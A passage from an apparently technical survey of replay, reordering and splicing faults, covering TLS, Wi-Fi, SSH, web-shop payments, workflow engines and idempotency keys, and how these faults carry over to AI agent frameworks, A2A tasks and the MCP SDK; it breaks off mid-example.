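Making approvals expire after an hour therefore doesn't prevent the misuse of Ben's approval if the supervisor gave it a minute ago. Labelling each approval with the refund it covers does prevent that, but preventing the second payment to Ana also requires single-use approvals.

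Syverson also sorted replays by destination. An attacker can send a message back to its sender, redirect it to a third party, or deliver it to the right recipient at the wrong time. A duplicate payment request is of the last kind. Its sender, recipient and contents are all correct, so checking names does not catch it.

### One approval for each payment

In 1997, Lowe defined several levels of strength for authentication. *Property Specification*, part of the manual for the protocol-checking program Tamarin, defines them as follows. Suppose Alice finishes a run that she believes was with Bob.

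- *Aliveness*: Bob has taken part in the protocol at some time, perhaps with somebody else.
- *Weak agreement*: Bob has taken part in a run that he believed was with Alice.
- *Non-injective agreement*: Bob was also playing the right role, and they agree on the data.
- *Injective agreement*: in addition, each run that Alice finishes has its own separate run on Bob's side.

*Injective Synchronisation* (Cremers, Mauw and de Vink, 2006) explains the last requirement with an electronic car key. The key sends an encrypted signal that nobody else can create, so any signal the car accepts must have come from the key at some point. But a thief who records the signal can send it again and open the car. Injective agreement requires a separate press of the key each time the car unlocks.

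The refund rule has the same form. Let *r* be one particular refund, and write A(*r*) for its approval and P(*r*) for its payment. For every payment P(*r*) at time *i*, the rule requires that:

- there is an approval A(*r*) at some time *j* < *i*, and
- there is no other payment P(*r*) at any time *i*′ ≠ *i*.

V A P P breaks the second condition. V P A breaks the first, because the approval comes too late, and paying Ana on Ben's approval breaks it because the approval names a different refund. (The shop needs a similar rule to make sure that V comes before A.)

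The requirement *j* < *i* can be redundant when the claim covers every run a protocol allows. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson, 2023) gives the argument for a Dolev-Yao attacker. If some run had the events in the wrong order, the attacker could discard every message after the early event, leaving a run in which the other event never happens. That run breaks the rule even without *j* < *i*. This argument doesn't apply to a monitor that checks a single finished record. The monitor needs the time condition to reject V P A, because the finished record contains the approval.

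Agreement concerns the data the parties end up with. Cremers and colleagues define a stricter property, *synchronisation*, which also requires every message to arrive as its sender sent it and in the prescribed order. An attacker can violate synchronisation without violating agreement by predicting a message and delivering it before the real sender has created it, as if someone guessed an approval code before the supervisor issued it. Such attacks are uncommon, and most of the protocols Cremers and colleagues examined that satisfied injective agreement also satisfied synchronisation.

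### Counters and transcripts

Once two parties share a key, they can protect the order of a long stream with *sequence numbers*. The sender numbers the messages and attaches a tag to each one:

tagₙ = MAC(*K*, *n*, *m*ₙ)

Here *m*ₙ is message number *n*, and MAC is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can compute without the key *K*. The receiver keeps its own count and checks each tag using the next number in that count. If an attacker deletes message 5, the receiver checks message 6 using the number 5, and the tag fails. Repeated and swapped messages fail in the same way. This check is history-aware, but the receiver has to store only one number to track the history.

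This works only after the parties have a key. To protect the *handshake*, the opening exchange in which they agree on one, both sides can hash all the messages they have sent and received and use the result in making their keys:

*h* = H(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ)  
*K* = KDF(*s*, *h*)

H produces a short fingerprint of the whole sequence, *s* is the secret the parties agreed on, and KDF is a function that turns these inputs into a key. If somebody changes, removes or reorders a message in transit, the two sides get different fingerprints and therefore different keys, so their next encrypted message fails. This method is called *transcript binding*. TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures most web traffic, uses it to make its keys.

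A matching transcript means that both sides saw the same messages in the same order, but each program still has to check that the protocol allows that order.

### TLS renegotiation: two clients in one stream

Older versions of TLS let a client and server repeat the handshake inside an existing connection, for example so that the server could request a certificate from the client. Ray and Dispensa (2009) disclosed in *Renegotiating TLS* that an attacker could use this *renegotiation* to join two clients' connections.

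The attacker opens a connection to the server, sends some data, and then forwards the handshake of another client. That client is starting a new connection, but the server treats the handshake as a renegotiation by its existing client. Both handshakes are valid, but the server treats the attacker's data and the client's data as one stream from one client, so it may carry out commands in the attacker's data with the client's authority. This splicing works even though the attacker cannot read what the client sends afterwards.

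*TLS/SSL Secure Renegotiation* (Rex, 2009) noted that all implemented versions from SSL 3.0 to TLS 1.2 had the flaw. Rex added that many applications wrongly assumed a login during or after renegotiation covered everything sent earlier on the connection. Ray and Dispensa reported practical attacks on then-recent versions of Microsoft's and Apache's web servers.

The flaw's practical impact was less clear. Blaine Wilson, in *TLS Renegotiation Vulnerability*, reports that a graduate student used it to steal Twitter login credentials within six days of the disclosure. The same slides quote IBM's security group, which judged the impact on most websites minimal because large web applications already put random nonces in their forms and an attacker could not supply the right one. In those applications, the nonce check happened to make up for a check that TLS lacked.

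In *TLS renegotiation issue*, Rescorla told the TLS working group that the obvious fix was to bind each negotiation cryptographically to the connection around it. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) Renegotiation Indication Extension* (Rescorla, Ray and colleagues, 2010) made this a standard. Each new handshake now carries a value from the previous handshake on the same connection. In the attack, the client has had no previous handshake, so its value does not match the server's, and the server aborts the handshake.

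### TLS state machines: skipped messages

A correct protocol does not help if the software implementing it accepts messages in the wrong order. In *A Messy State of the Union* (2015), Beurdouche and colleagues sent TLS libraries message sequences that the standard forbids and recorded which ones the libraries accepted.

The worst case of skipping involved the TLS library in Java. A client using it would accept a server's certificate followed immediately by the message that ends the handshake, without requiring the steps in which the server proves it holds the certificate's private key and the two sides turn on encryption. Certificates are public, so an attacker on the network could send any website's genuine certificate and pose as that site to a Java client, which would send its data unencrypted. A transcript check does not prevent this, since the attacker and the client agree on the few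 messages they exchanged.

The researchers traced such faults to the way the libraries combined several versions of the handshake. Each version has its own legal order of messages, and some messages are optional or occur in only one version. A program that handles all the versions with shared code can accept a sequence that none of them allows.

The same study found the FREAK attack, in which a client accepts a message that belongs to a different version of the handshake. The message carries a weak key of a kind left over from 1990s US export rules. The attack affected clients that used OpenSSL or the TLS libraries from Apple or Microsoft. Vendors fixed the libraries by making them reject messages that the handshake version in use does not allow. The researchers also wrote a new state machine for OpenSSL and proved that it followed their specification.

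### KRACK: a repeated message in Wi-Fi

When a device joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it and the access point exchange four messages. The device starts using its new encryption key after the third, and confirms this with the fourth. Radio links lose messages, so an access point that gets no confirmation sends the third message again.

Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) found in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that many devices installed the same key again when they received a second copy of the third message in the Wi-Fi handshake. This reset the device's packet counter to its starting value. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message, which makes the access point resend the third. The repeated message is genuine and the standard allows the access point to send it. The fault is that the device installs the key twice instead of once.

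The counter matters because the device uses it, along with the key, to generate a stream of bits that hides each packet. If two packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ use the same stream *k*, the encrypted packets are *c*₁ = *p*₁ ⊕ *k* and *c*₂ = *p*₂ ⊕ *k*, where ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit and any string combined with itself cancels out. Then:

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂

The keystream cancels out, so an eavesdropper who knows or can guess one packet can work out the other. Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some form of the attack. Linux and Android 6 devices were especially vulnerable because they could install an all-zero key.

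Software updates fixed the problem without a new protocol. A device may still accept the repeated message and confirm it again, but it must not reinstall a key it is already using. Researchers had earlier proved the four-message exchange secure, and their proofs remained valid. But the proofs did not cover installing a key twice, because the researchers had not modelled when a device installs it.

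### Terrapin: a missing message in SSH

Administrators use the SSH protocol to log in to remote computers. SSH numbers its messages, which should reveal a missing one, but *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed how to remove a message without causing a mismatch in the numbering.

SSH numbered messages starting with the first unencrypted one and did not reset the counter when encryption began. Before encryption began, an attacker between the two sides could insert a message that the receiver counted but otherwise ignored. SSH hashed only parts of the handshake into its keys, and those parts did not include the inserted message. The attacker could then delete a message from the start of the encrypted part, which made the numbers match again, so each later message passed its own check.

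The attack worked with only some of SSH's encryption methods, but about 77% of the SSH servers the researchers found on the internet supported at least one method that was exploitable in practice. The attacker usually gained little. An attacker could delete the message that announces optional features, and the two sides might then leave out a defence such as OpenSSH's protection against timing a user's keystrokes. The consequences were more serious in another program, AsyncSSH, where further bugs let an attacker log a user in to an account the attacker controlled.

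The fix, called strict key exchange, resets the counters when encryption starts and forbids extra messages during the first handshake. Both sides must support it, so an updated client is still exposed when it connects to an old server using a vulnerable method.

### A replay that TLS 1.3 accepts

The designers of TLS 1.3 knowingly left one replay risk in place. Normally a client must wait for a reply from the server before sending data. A client that has connected before can send *early data* with its first message, encrypted with a key from the previous connection. This saves a round trip, which people notice on slow networks.

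The client sends early data before the server has replied, so the data cannot contain a fresh nonce from the server. An attacker can copy the client's first message and send it again, and the copy will decrypt correctly. The TLS 1.3 standard (2018) explicitly does not guarantee protection against replay between connections for this data.

A server can reduce the risk by accepting each saved key only once, or by remembering recent first messages and rejecting old ones. The second method resembles Needham and Schroeder's register for mail. Large websites have servers in many places, though, and sharing such a register among them adds delay, which early data is meant to avoid. Servers usually allow early data only for requests that are safe to repeat, such as fetching a page. A server that receives anything else early can ask the client to send it again after the handshake.

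Even a perfect register would not catch every repeat. One server may receive the early data and act on it while the attacker makes the client believe that the attempt failed. The client then completes a normal handshake with another server and sends the request again. The two requests are separate messages under different keys, so TLS cannot detect that they are for the same payment. The application has to detect the repeat, for instance with an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when a client resends a request.

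(This risk is separate from a gap in one formal analysis of TLS 1.3. Wilson and colleagues point out that the analysis proved a non-injective form of agreement. Its result therefore does not rule out replay, though they stress that this does not mean such an attack exists.)

### From protocols to agents

The repairs carry over to agents fairly directly when a task's steps have a fixed order. For example, an approval can be single-use and specify the refund it covers, and a tool result can carry the identifier of the call that requested it. The harness or the payment service can do this bookkeeping without the language model.

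Transcript binding is harder to apply to agents. A supervisor's approval could include a hash of the agent's whole run up to that point, and the payment service could refuse to pay if the run no longer matched. But a harmless step between approval and payment, such as looking up the order again, would change the hash. Binding the approval only to the facts it depends on, such as the customer, amount and card, would cause fewer false alarms. But someone would have to decide which facts matter, and any fact they forgot would leave a gap, as the unhashed messages did in SSH.

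The larger difference is that protocols have a specification. At each point in a TLS handshake, the standard lists the messages that may come next, and a program can end the connection if it receives anything else. This usually does little harm, because the client tries again. An agent that has to "sort out Ana's refund" has no such list. It may read the order three times, ask a question, or check the delivery status first, and none of these is wrong. An operator can write down the sequence of V, A and P, but probably not of everything else the agent might do. The TLS libraries contained mistakes even though they were written to a standard, so an operator who combines several refund procedures in one agent should expect similar mistakes.

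Protocol proofs also assume that honest parties follow the protocol exactly. Needham and Schroeder assumed that each party had a secure environment to compute in, and the honest parties in their protocols never forget a rule or mix up two nonces. A language model can make both mistakes, which is another reason to keep the checks outside the model.

The attacker is different too, because an agent's tool calls usually travel over TLS and an outsider on the network cannot easily reorder or copy them. A misplaced message is more likely to come from a queue, a cache or a retry inside the system, and TLS does not protect against these. If the harness in the refund example times out and sends Ana's payment again over the same connection, the second request gets the next sequence number and a correct tag, so TLS accepts it as a new message.

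## Web shops and workflow engines: skipped, repeated and retried steps

The pages of a web shop take a customer through a purchase in order: fill the cart, check out, pay, see the confirmation. But the customer controls the browser and can send the shop's server any request at any time. If the server relies on the pages to enforce this sequence, it may confirm a purchase the customer never paid for.

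MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues software weaknesses, calls this fault "improper enforcement of behavioral workflow". Under its *CWE-841* definition, a program has the fault if users must perform several actions in sequence and the program does not make sure that they do. One of MITRE's examples is a file server that requires a login before it sends a file but not before it lists a directory, so a stranger can read the list without logging in. Adding one condition to the code for the list command fixes this.

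The definition covers steps that users take out of order, leave out, interrupt or take too late. It omits repeated steps and steps from another session, so it fits reordering better than replay or splicing. MITRE has a separate class, CWE-696, for programs that do their own work in the wrong order. With agents, the class depends on which program is at fault. A payment service that accepts P before A fits the definition above, while a harness that sends P too early falls under CWE-696.

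Recent cases include ordinary software as well as tools for agents. CVELogic's *CWE-841* lists 47 published vulnerabilities under the class. In one from April 2026, versions of the cryptography library Botan earlier than 3.11.1 processed application data on a TLS 1.3 connection before the message that finishes the handshake had arrived. In another, from May 2026, versions of the forum software YetAnotherForum.NET earlier than 4.0.5 carried out an action requested from an administrator page and only then ran the filter that redirects the visitor elsewhere, which is V P A in another setting. The list also includes a 2026 flaw in AutoGPT, a workflow platform for agents. The number of entries is a poor count of order faults because the label is applied loosely. For example, one entry is a pharmacy program that fails to check the quantity in a sale, which has little to do with order.

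### One payment for several orders

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *How to Shop for Free Online*, studied shops that take payment through an outside service such as PayPal, Amazon Payments or Google Checkout. The shop and the payment service each have only some of the facts about a purchase, and the customer's browser carries many of the messages between them.

The researchers read the source code of two shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, and the code Amazon gave shops for checking its signatures. They also tested two large stores, Buy.com and JR.com, without access to their source code. They assumed an attacker who is a customer and can call the public interfaces in any order with any values, but cannot forge a signature. For each value in a message, they noted who had created it and whether the customer could change it. They then looked for places where the customer could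 influence the shop's decision about whether an order had been paid for.

Their rule for a correct purchase resembles the refund rule for injective agreement. A shop may mark an item as paid only if it owns the item, the customer's payment goes to this shop, the payment is for this purchase and for one item only, and the amount equals the price.

The paper describes nine flaws. In five of them, a shop accepted something genuine in the wrong place or at the wrong time:

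| Shop and payment method | Fault | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| NopCommerce, Amazon Simple Pay | accepted proof of a payment to a different seller | splicing |
| Interspire, PayPal Express | combined one order's signed number with another order's payment | splicing |
| Interspire, PayPal Standard | accepted one signed payment notice for several orders | replay |
| Interspire, Google Checkout | let the cart change after the customer had started to pay | reordering |
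| Buy.com, PayPal Express | accepted one order's payment token for a second order | replay |

The other four are faults of content. Two let the customer choose the price, and two let the customer forge a confirmation.

A check that tracks earlier steps can still fail, as it did in Interspire's integration with PayPal Standard. The program accepted a payment notice only for an order with the status PENDING, then set the status to PAID, so nobody could use a notice twice on one order. But it did not record which notices had been used, and if a notice had no order number, it took the number from the customer's browser. Since each new order was pending, a customer could reuse the notice from one payment to settle any number of orders at the same price.

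In the Google Checkout fault, the customer agreed to pay for one cart, the cart changed, and Interspire built the order from the later version. This follows the same sequence as the edited refund, A E P, in the theory of monitors with shallow memory.

In the NopCommerce case, Amazon's signature was correct and nobody had altered the message, but the shop never checked which seller had received the money. Wang and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty was binding, which means protecting the links between fields in different messages, and that the integrity of single fields was not a big problem.

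To see whether stores' later checks would catch such orders, the researchers placed at least eight with real stores, under a lawyer's guidance. They made sure that no store lost money, for instance by paying the balance or returning the goods. One small store asked for the missing $9.74, though the researchers suspected that someone there had noticed it by chance. When the researchers told Buy.com that they had not paid for an item, customer service replied that its records showed a charge of $5.99. The records were wrong but consistent with each other, so an audit of the final records would not have found the error.

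Vendors fixed all nine flaws. Amazon released new signature-checking code 15 days after the report and later stopped serving requests from the old version.

It is hard to show that no such flaw remains. Wang and colleagues built a model of Interspire's checkout and had a program search every sequence of up to six calls. In about six minutes per payment method, it found all the Interspire flaws they had found by hand, and a simpler version of one of them. They then repaired the model and tried to prove it safe. At seven calls, the computer ran out of memory for three of the four payment methods. With all four methods together, it ran out at six, and the running time grew from 926 seconds at four calls to 17,384 seconds at five. Many of the known attacks took five or six calls, so the proofs covered sequences barely longer than those attacks. A modern computer would get further than a 2011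 desktop with 4 GB of memory, but the search grows so fast with each added call that the gain would be limited.

The paper also suggests that the shops had these faults because each shop's own programmers had to get the order of calls right. Formally analysed payment protocols already existed, but as far as the researchers knew, no online shop used them. Shops instead used programming interfaces that came with guides and sample code. An agent's operator usually receives its tools in much the same form.

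### Learning the order from six purchases

Pellegrino and Balzarotti (2014), in *Toward Black-Box Detection of Logic Flaws in Web Applications*, automated the search for logic flaws without using source code. They installed seven popular open-source shop programs, connected them to PayPal's test service in 12 configurations, and recorded six sessions per program of test customers making ordinary purchases. From these recordings, their tool built a map of each shop's pages and identified patterns, such as a page that no customer visited twice, steps that always followed one another, or a page that every customer visited.

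The tool then generated 3,145 tests, each of which broke one regularity. A test might repeat a one-time step, return to an earlier part of a fixed sequence, skip a page, or use a value from another session. To decide whether a test had exposed a fault, the researchers wrote the shop's rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. Slightly shortened, it is:

confirmed(*S*) ⇒ O( paid(*U*, *I*, *S*) ∧ O( agreed(*U*, *I*, *S*) ) )

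Here O means "at some earlier time", ⇒ means "implies" and ∧ means "and". This history-aware check requires that, before shop *S* confirms an order, user *U* has agreed to buy item *I* from *S* and then paid *S* its price.

In 909 of the tests, a shop confirmed an order in breach of the rule. In 849 of these, the shop displayed the wrong page but its internal records were correct. The tool could not detect this because it had access only to the pages, so the researchers checked the records by hand. The remaining 60 tests exposed ten previously unknown flaws. The paper counts five that let a buyer pay less or nothing, although its list marks six as exploitable. OpenCart and TomatoCart, for example, accepted PayPal's identifiers for one payment as proof of payment for another order, and the identifiers kept working until PayPal's time limit ran out.

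Pellegrino and Balzarotti reported the exploitable flaws to the developers. If a developer did not reply within two weeks, they also told US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. They do not say how many flaws were fixed.

All ten flaws came from tests that skipped pages or carried values between sessions. The 718 tests that repeated a one-time step or returned to part of a fixed sequence found none. The shops may have handled repetition well, but the rule is weak at detecting repetition flaws. It requires an earlier payment, not a separate payment for each order, so two confirmations after one payment in the same session would satisfy it. It also can't add up prices, as the researchers point out.

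Neither study measured how common these faults are. Both teams chose well-known products and searched until they found something, which works for finding flaws but not for estimating a rate. The share of tests that exposed a flaw, one in 52, depends on the test generator as much as on the shops. Pellegrino and Balzarotti estimated from search results that their seven programs ran almost 14 million shops, but many of those may have used other versions or payment methods. MITRE states that attackers frequently exploit business-logic flaws in real systems, and adds in the same note that the classification of such flaws is under-studied.

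### How a workflow engine keeps order

A workflow engine is a program that keeps steps in order. For each case, such as one refund, it records which steps are complete and allows only the steps that may come next. Interspire's PENDING and PAID are a very small version of this.

Some rules also concern who performs a step. Bertino, Ferrari and Atluri (1999), in *The Specification and Enforcement of Authorization Constraints in Workflow Management Systems*, use a tax refund with four tasks:

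1. A clerk prepares the cheque.
2. Two different managers each approve or reject it.
3. Another manager collects their decisions.
4. A clerk who did not prepare the cheque issues or voids it.

The engine starts a task only when the previous one is complete. One refund needs at least two clerks and three managers, a *separation of duty* that prevents anyone from committing fraud alone.

The engine can check part of this before any work begins. If the office has only one manager, for example, nobody can do the second task without breaking the rules. Other parts depend on what has already happened. A clerk who prepared Ana's cheque may issue Ben's but not Ana's, so the engine has to record who prepared each cheque. A per-step check that confirms only that the person is a clerk would let the same clerk prepare and issue Ana's cheque. Bertino and colleagues found that earlier role-based access-control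 models could not express all such rules, partly because they kept no history of events. One sample rule in their paper also requires the engine to count failures, because it bars a person from trying a task again after more than four failed attempts in the same workflow.

Separation of duty assumes the participants are independent. If an operator assigns the clerk's and the manager's tasks to two sessions of the same language model, the engine records two names, but one misleading document could cause both sessions to make the same mistake.

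Engines also have to survive crashes. Temporal's *Activity Definition* documents one that splits a program into workflow code, which determines the next step, and "activities", which do the work outside, such as calling a payment service. When an activity finishes, the engine writes its result to an event history. After a crash, another machine runs the workflow code again from the start, but wherever the history contains a completed activity, the engine supplies the recorded result and does not perform the activity again. Developers call this *durable execution*. (They also call the second pass through the code "replay", which has nothing to do with the attack.)

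This works only if the code takes the same path the second time. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues assume that between unpredictable events, such as the arrival of a message, a program in a given state always behaves the same way. If the system logs those events and replays them in order, it recreates the state from before the crash. A language model's output is unpredictable too, and Temporal lists calls to language models among the activities. A restarted agent then gets the model's earlier answer from the history instead of making a new call, which might produce a different plan.

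An event history preserves whatever order the steps had. If the model chose V P A, the engine will restore V P A after a crash, so the operator still needs a separate rule that forbids the early payment.

### A $500 payment and a lost acknowledgement

The engine records a result only after receiving it, which leaves a gap. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier $500.

1. The engine assigns the payment to a worker, one of the machines that perform activities.
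2. The worker asks the payment service to send $500.
3. The service sends the money and reports success to the worker.
4. The worker crashes before it can pass the report on.
5. The engine's time limit for the activity runs out.
6. The engine assigns the payment to another worker, which asks for $500 again.

The supplier now has $1,000, although there is no attacker and no component has broken its own rules. Temporal warns of duplicate charges in this situation.

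The engine's history would be the same if the worker had crashed before sending the first request, so the engine can't use it to tell the two situations apart and has to do the same thing in both. The table gives the amount the supplier ends up with, assuming any retry succeeds.

| When the worker crashed | Engine retries | Engine gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Before sending the request | $500 | $0 |
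| After the payment | $1,000 | $500 |

Neither policy gives $500 in both rows. Retrying gives *at-least-once* execution, meaning that the step happens once or more, and giving up gives *at-most-once* execution. Temporal promises at-least-once execution in *What is idempotency?*. Its documentation adds that the engine will record a retried activity as completed exactly once, but that refers to the entry in the history, and the payment itself may have happened twice.

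AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, from the documentation of Amazon's cloud service, offers both. By default, the software starts a step without waiting for confirmation that it has recorded the start, and after an interruption it runs the step again. In the other mode it waits for that confirmation first. If it later finds a recorded start with no result, it reports an interruption and does not run the step again. Even then, a separate retry setting can start a new attempt, so developers who want at most one payment have to turn retries off as well. (The page says in one place that this combination guarantees exactly one execution. It can also produce none, if the machine fails between recording the start and sending the request.)

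### How an idempotency key removes the second payment

The engine cannot distinguish the two crashes, but the payment service has a record of whether it paid. An idempotency key lets the service match a repeated request to that record. The engine creates a key for the supplier's payment and saves it before the first attempt. The service pays $500 and stores the key with the result. When the second worker sends the same key, the service returns the stored result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the service finds no stored key and pays the $500 then.

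Jena and Dalal (2025), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, a draft internet standard, set out what a server should do in each case:

- If the key is new, process the request.
- If the key belongs to a completed request with the same contents, return the earlier result.
- If the first request is still in progress, report a conflict.
- If the key arrives with different contents, refuse the request.

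Stripe, Adyen, PayPal and other payment companies already use idempotency keys under various names. To check whether a retry has the same contents as the original request, the server can store a fingerprint of the original, such as a checksum. This causes problems for agents that reword a request when they retry it, because the fingerprints may no longer match.

AWS warns developers to create the key inside a recorded step. If the workflow code generates a random key outside one, it will generate a different key after a crash, and the service will treat the retry as a new payment. A key made from the supplier's name and the amount is too broad, because it would block a second, legitimate invoice for $500.

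Temporal suggests making an idempotency key by combining the identifiers of the workflow execution and the activity. This key stays the same across retries and crashes, but if somebody starts a second workflow for the same invoice, its key is different and the supplier gets paid twice. A key made from the invoice number would be safer here, since the company owes one payment per invoice however many workflows handle it.

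The service has to store the key and make the payment as one indivisible operation. If it pays first and crashes before storing the key, it has no record of the payment, and a retry can make it pay again. AWS recommends a database transaction or a conditional write, which adds an entry only if no entry with that identifier exists.

Services also eventually delete old keys. Needham and Schroeder's mail register could do this safely because its messages carried timestamps. A random key has no date, so once the service deletes it, a late copy of the request looks new. Jena and Dalal allow servers to require time-based keys so they can refuse expired ones.

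The draft also describes a leak between clients. If keys are easy to guess, one client can send another's key and receive the stored result of that client's request. The proposed remedy is to look up results by the key combined with something specific to the client that only the server knows. This is another use of binding, which here keeps a result from crossing into another session.

A key identifies a repeat but doesn't show whether the payment should happen. The sequence V P A passes with a valid key, and so does a payment to Ana on Ben's approval. If a confused agent decides on its own to pay the supplier again, the harness may treat this as a new action and give it a new key. Only a single-use approval, or a key tied to the invoice, would stop that second payment.

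### The output commit problem

Some systems recover from a failure by returning to a checkpoint, a state saved before the failure. Inside a computer system, this can undo almost anything. If one program returns to a point before it sent a message, the recovery software can also return the recipient to a point before it received the message. Elnozahy and colleagues call the programs' combined state consistent if every message received by one program is shown as sent in the sender's state.

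A system that rolls back to an earlier state cannot undo what it has already sent to the outside world. The survey's examples are a printer, which cannot unprint a character, and a cash machine, which cannot recover the notes it has paid out. The *output commit problem* is that, before sending any output, a system must make sure it can recover the state from which it sends that output, whatever fails later.

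Suppose the agent saves a checkpoint after the approval, pays the $500, crashes, and restarts from the checkpoint. The restored record shows an approved invoice and no payment, although the supplier already has the money, so the agent is likely to pay again. Asking the supplier to return the $500 would add another step rather than undo the first payment, and that step could also fail or happen twice.

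Saving more often shortens the time during which a crash can leave the outcome unclear, but doesn't eliminate it. Even if the system saves its state just before the payment, it can still crash between saving and paying, or between paying and recording the result. The restored program then faces the same two possibilities as the engine in the table. It has to check with the payment service whether the payment went through, or send the request again with the original key.

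Restoring the agent's checkpoint also rolls back a history-aware monitor if the monitor stores its history there. The approval then appears unused, so the monitor allows the second $500 payment. The record of used approvals has to be kept where the restoration doesn't change it, for instance in the payment service's own database.

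## Bug reports and security advisories from agent software

Most developers build their harness on a framework instead of writing it from scratch. A framework is a library that calls the model, runs the tools and saves checkpoints, so a fault in the framework affects every agent that uses it.

Public evidence of such faults comes from security advisories, bug reports and forum posts. In a security advisory, a project confirms a vulnerability and usually names the version that fixes it. Most advisories receive a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue. Bug reports and forum posts are weaker evidence because they may describe one user's mistake.

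### Tools that fire twice

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 agent frameworks for problems with the external effects of tool calls. Its counts add up to at least 45 issues, from one each for OpenHands and Vercel AI to eight or more for LangGraph.

Most of their examples are replays. A CrewAI program ran twice and sent its emails again, and retries in the workflow tool n8n caused repeated charges. In Claude Code, a tool ran twice after the user had approved the call, much as the shop paid twice after Ana's supervisor approved one payment.

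In LangGraph, pausing a program can make it repeat an action. A LangGraph program consists of units called nodes, and a node can stop to wait for a person's answer. When the answer arrives, the framework restarts the node from its beginning, so if the node sent an email before it stopped, it sends the email again. According to Zheng and colleagues, a LangGraph maintainer confirmed the problem and acknowledged that the architecture makes it difficult to fix.

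The survey also cites a 2024 bug report about HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and access tokens for other programs. Someone used a single-use token to save a snapshot of the database, and the token reappeared when they restored the snapshot. Presumably Vault took the snapshot just before deleting the token. Restoring an agent's checkpoint can likewise make a used approval look unused.

Zheng and colleagues found that none of the 12 frameworks enforces exactly-once effects at the tool boundary, where a call leaves the agent for an outside service. A framework can't guarantee this without the service's help, but it could at least manage the idempotency keys. Developers are instead advised to make their tools safe to retry. Zheng and colleagues consider this advice inadequate, partly because of their own experiment with restored checkpoints.

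The finding about exactly-once effects is more informative than the counts. The paper does not explain how the researchers searched for issues or what they counted as an issue, and it cites only one source per framework, so readers cannot check most of the 45. The cited examples also describe different kinds of problem. The LiveKit example concerns duplicate requests to the language model, which double costs, and the Cursor example concerns an undo function that also reverts other agents' work. The source for Google's ADK is the product's own documentation, where Google openly describes the output commit problem as a limit of the rewind feature, since rewinding a session cannot undo its outside effects.

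The counts also aren't rates, because nobody knows how many runs produced them. LangGraph may have more reports than Vercel AI because more people use it, or because its users write more reports.

*Agent with Checkpointer Reusing Tool Results in Continuing Conversations*, by the LangChain user juancarlos_la, describes an agent that relied on an earlier tool result later in the conversation when it should have called the tool again. The framework may not be at fault, because a checkpoint is supposed to restore old results to the record, and the model has to make a new call when a new question needs one. The user's model was a version of Claude 3 from February 2024.

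### A signed message accepted again

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can take instructions from chat services. One of these, Nextcloud Talk, notifies the agent of new messages through a *webhook*, a request that one web service sends to another when something happens. The project's advisory in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes how OpenClaw could process the same notification twice (*GHSA-r9q5-c7qc-p26w*, 2026).

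Each notification carried a code computed from a shared secret, a random value and the message body. OpenClaw checked this code, so an attacker could not forge or alter a message. But OpenClaw kept no lasting record of the notifications it had processed, so it could accept an old one as new after a restart or once a fixed time window had passed. If OpenClaw had stored the random values, it could have used them as nonces to detect repeats.

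For each account, the repaired version keeps a record that survives a restart, and it checks this record before the message has any effect. If the operator has configured the chat server's address, OpenClaw also checks that the notification came from that address.

The advisory rates the fault as moderate. An attacker first had to capture a genuine signed request, and the fault affected only installations that used Nextcloud Talk. The result was duplicate actions or noise. The harm from a duplicate depends on the message, since repeating "What's on my calendar?" is harmless but repeating "Pay the supplier" could send a second payment.

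### Results out of order

Reports of reordering are less common. In *Race Condition with Parallel Tool Calls*, a LangGraph user describes an agent that called several tools at once. The responses sometimes entered the message history in the wrong order, and OpenAI's API then rejected the whole conversation, because responses to every tool call must follow the message that made the calls.

The user saw this as a reliability problem, and it was one. The agent stopped working because OpenAI's interface applies a narrow history-aware check, which matches calls with responses. The interface has no rule that a supervisor must approve a refund before the agent pays it, so V P A would have raised no error. This may partly explain the shortage of reports, since developers notice when a conversation crashes, but a run with an early payment can look successful.

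### A paused task is not an approved task

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets one agent give work to another. Since version 1.0.0, released in March 2026, an agent can pause a task and signal that it needs authorization, for instance before restarting a company's payment system. If another agent assigned the task, that agent can pause its own task too, so the request moves up the chain until it reaches a person.

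This state coordinates the work of the agents and people involved in a task but does not itself grant permission, though a developer could easily assume it does. Under section 7.6.4 of the specification's working draft, as quoted in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), agents must not treat the change of state "by itself, as authorization for any particular operation". They also must not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages on the same task, unless the implementation, the credential's issuer or a protocol extension defines it that way.

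Suppose Ana's refund runs as an A2A task. The agent pauses, the supervisor approves $200, and the task resumes. Ana then asks for another $50 in the same task. The task's history contains a pause for authorization and an approval, but neither covers the $50.

The draft does not provide the missing binding, and it leaves open what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, points out that a request in A2A has no field that names the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from ordinary text. The protocol therefore has no standard name for "refund $200 to Ana" that an approval could cite. The task has an identifier, but an approval bound only to that identifier would also cover the $50.

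AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the requesting agent declares the operation it wants. The declaration could only narrow the agent's existing permissions, because otherwise an agent could gain new ones by claiming them. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

### One client's answer sent to another

The clearest case of splicing comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that an agent's program, the client, uses to request tools and data from a server. The MCP project publishes a TypeScript library, or SDK, for writing clients and servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) records that versions 1.10.0 to 1.25.3 of the SDK could send one client's response to another client.

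GCVE's *GHSA-345P-7CG4-V4C7* (2026), which reproduces the project's advisory, describes two faults. One arises when a server uses a single connection object for several clients. Each client numbers its requests from 0, so two clients can easily use the same number at the same time:

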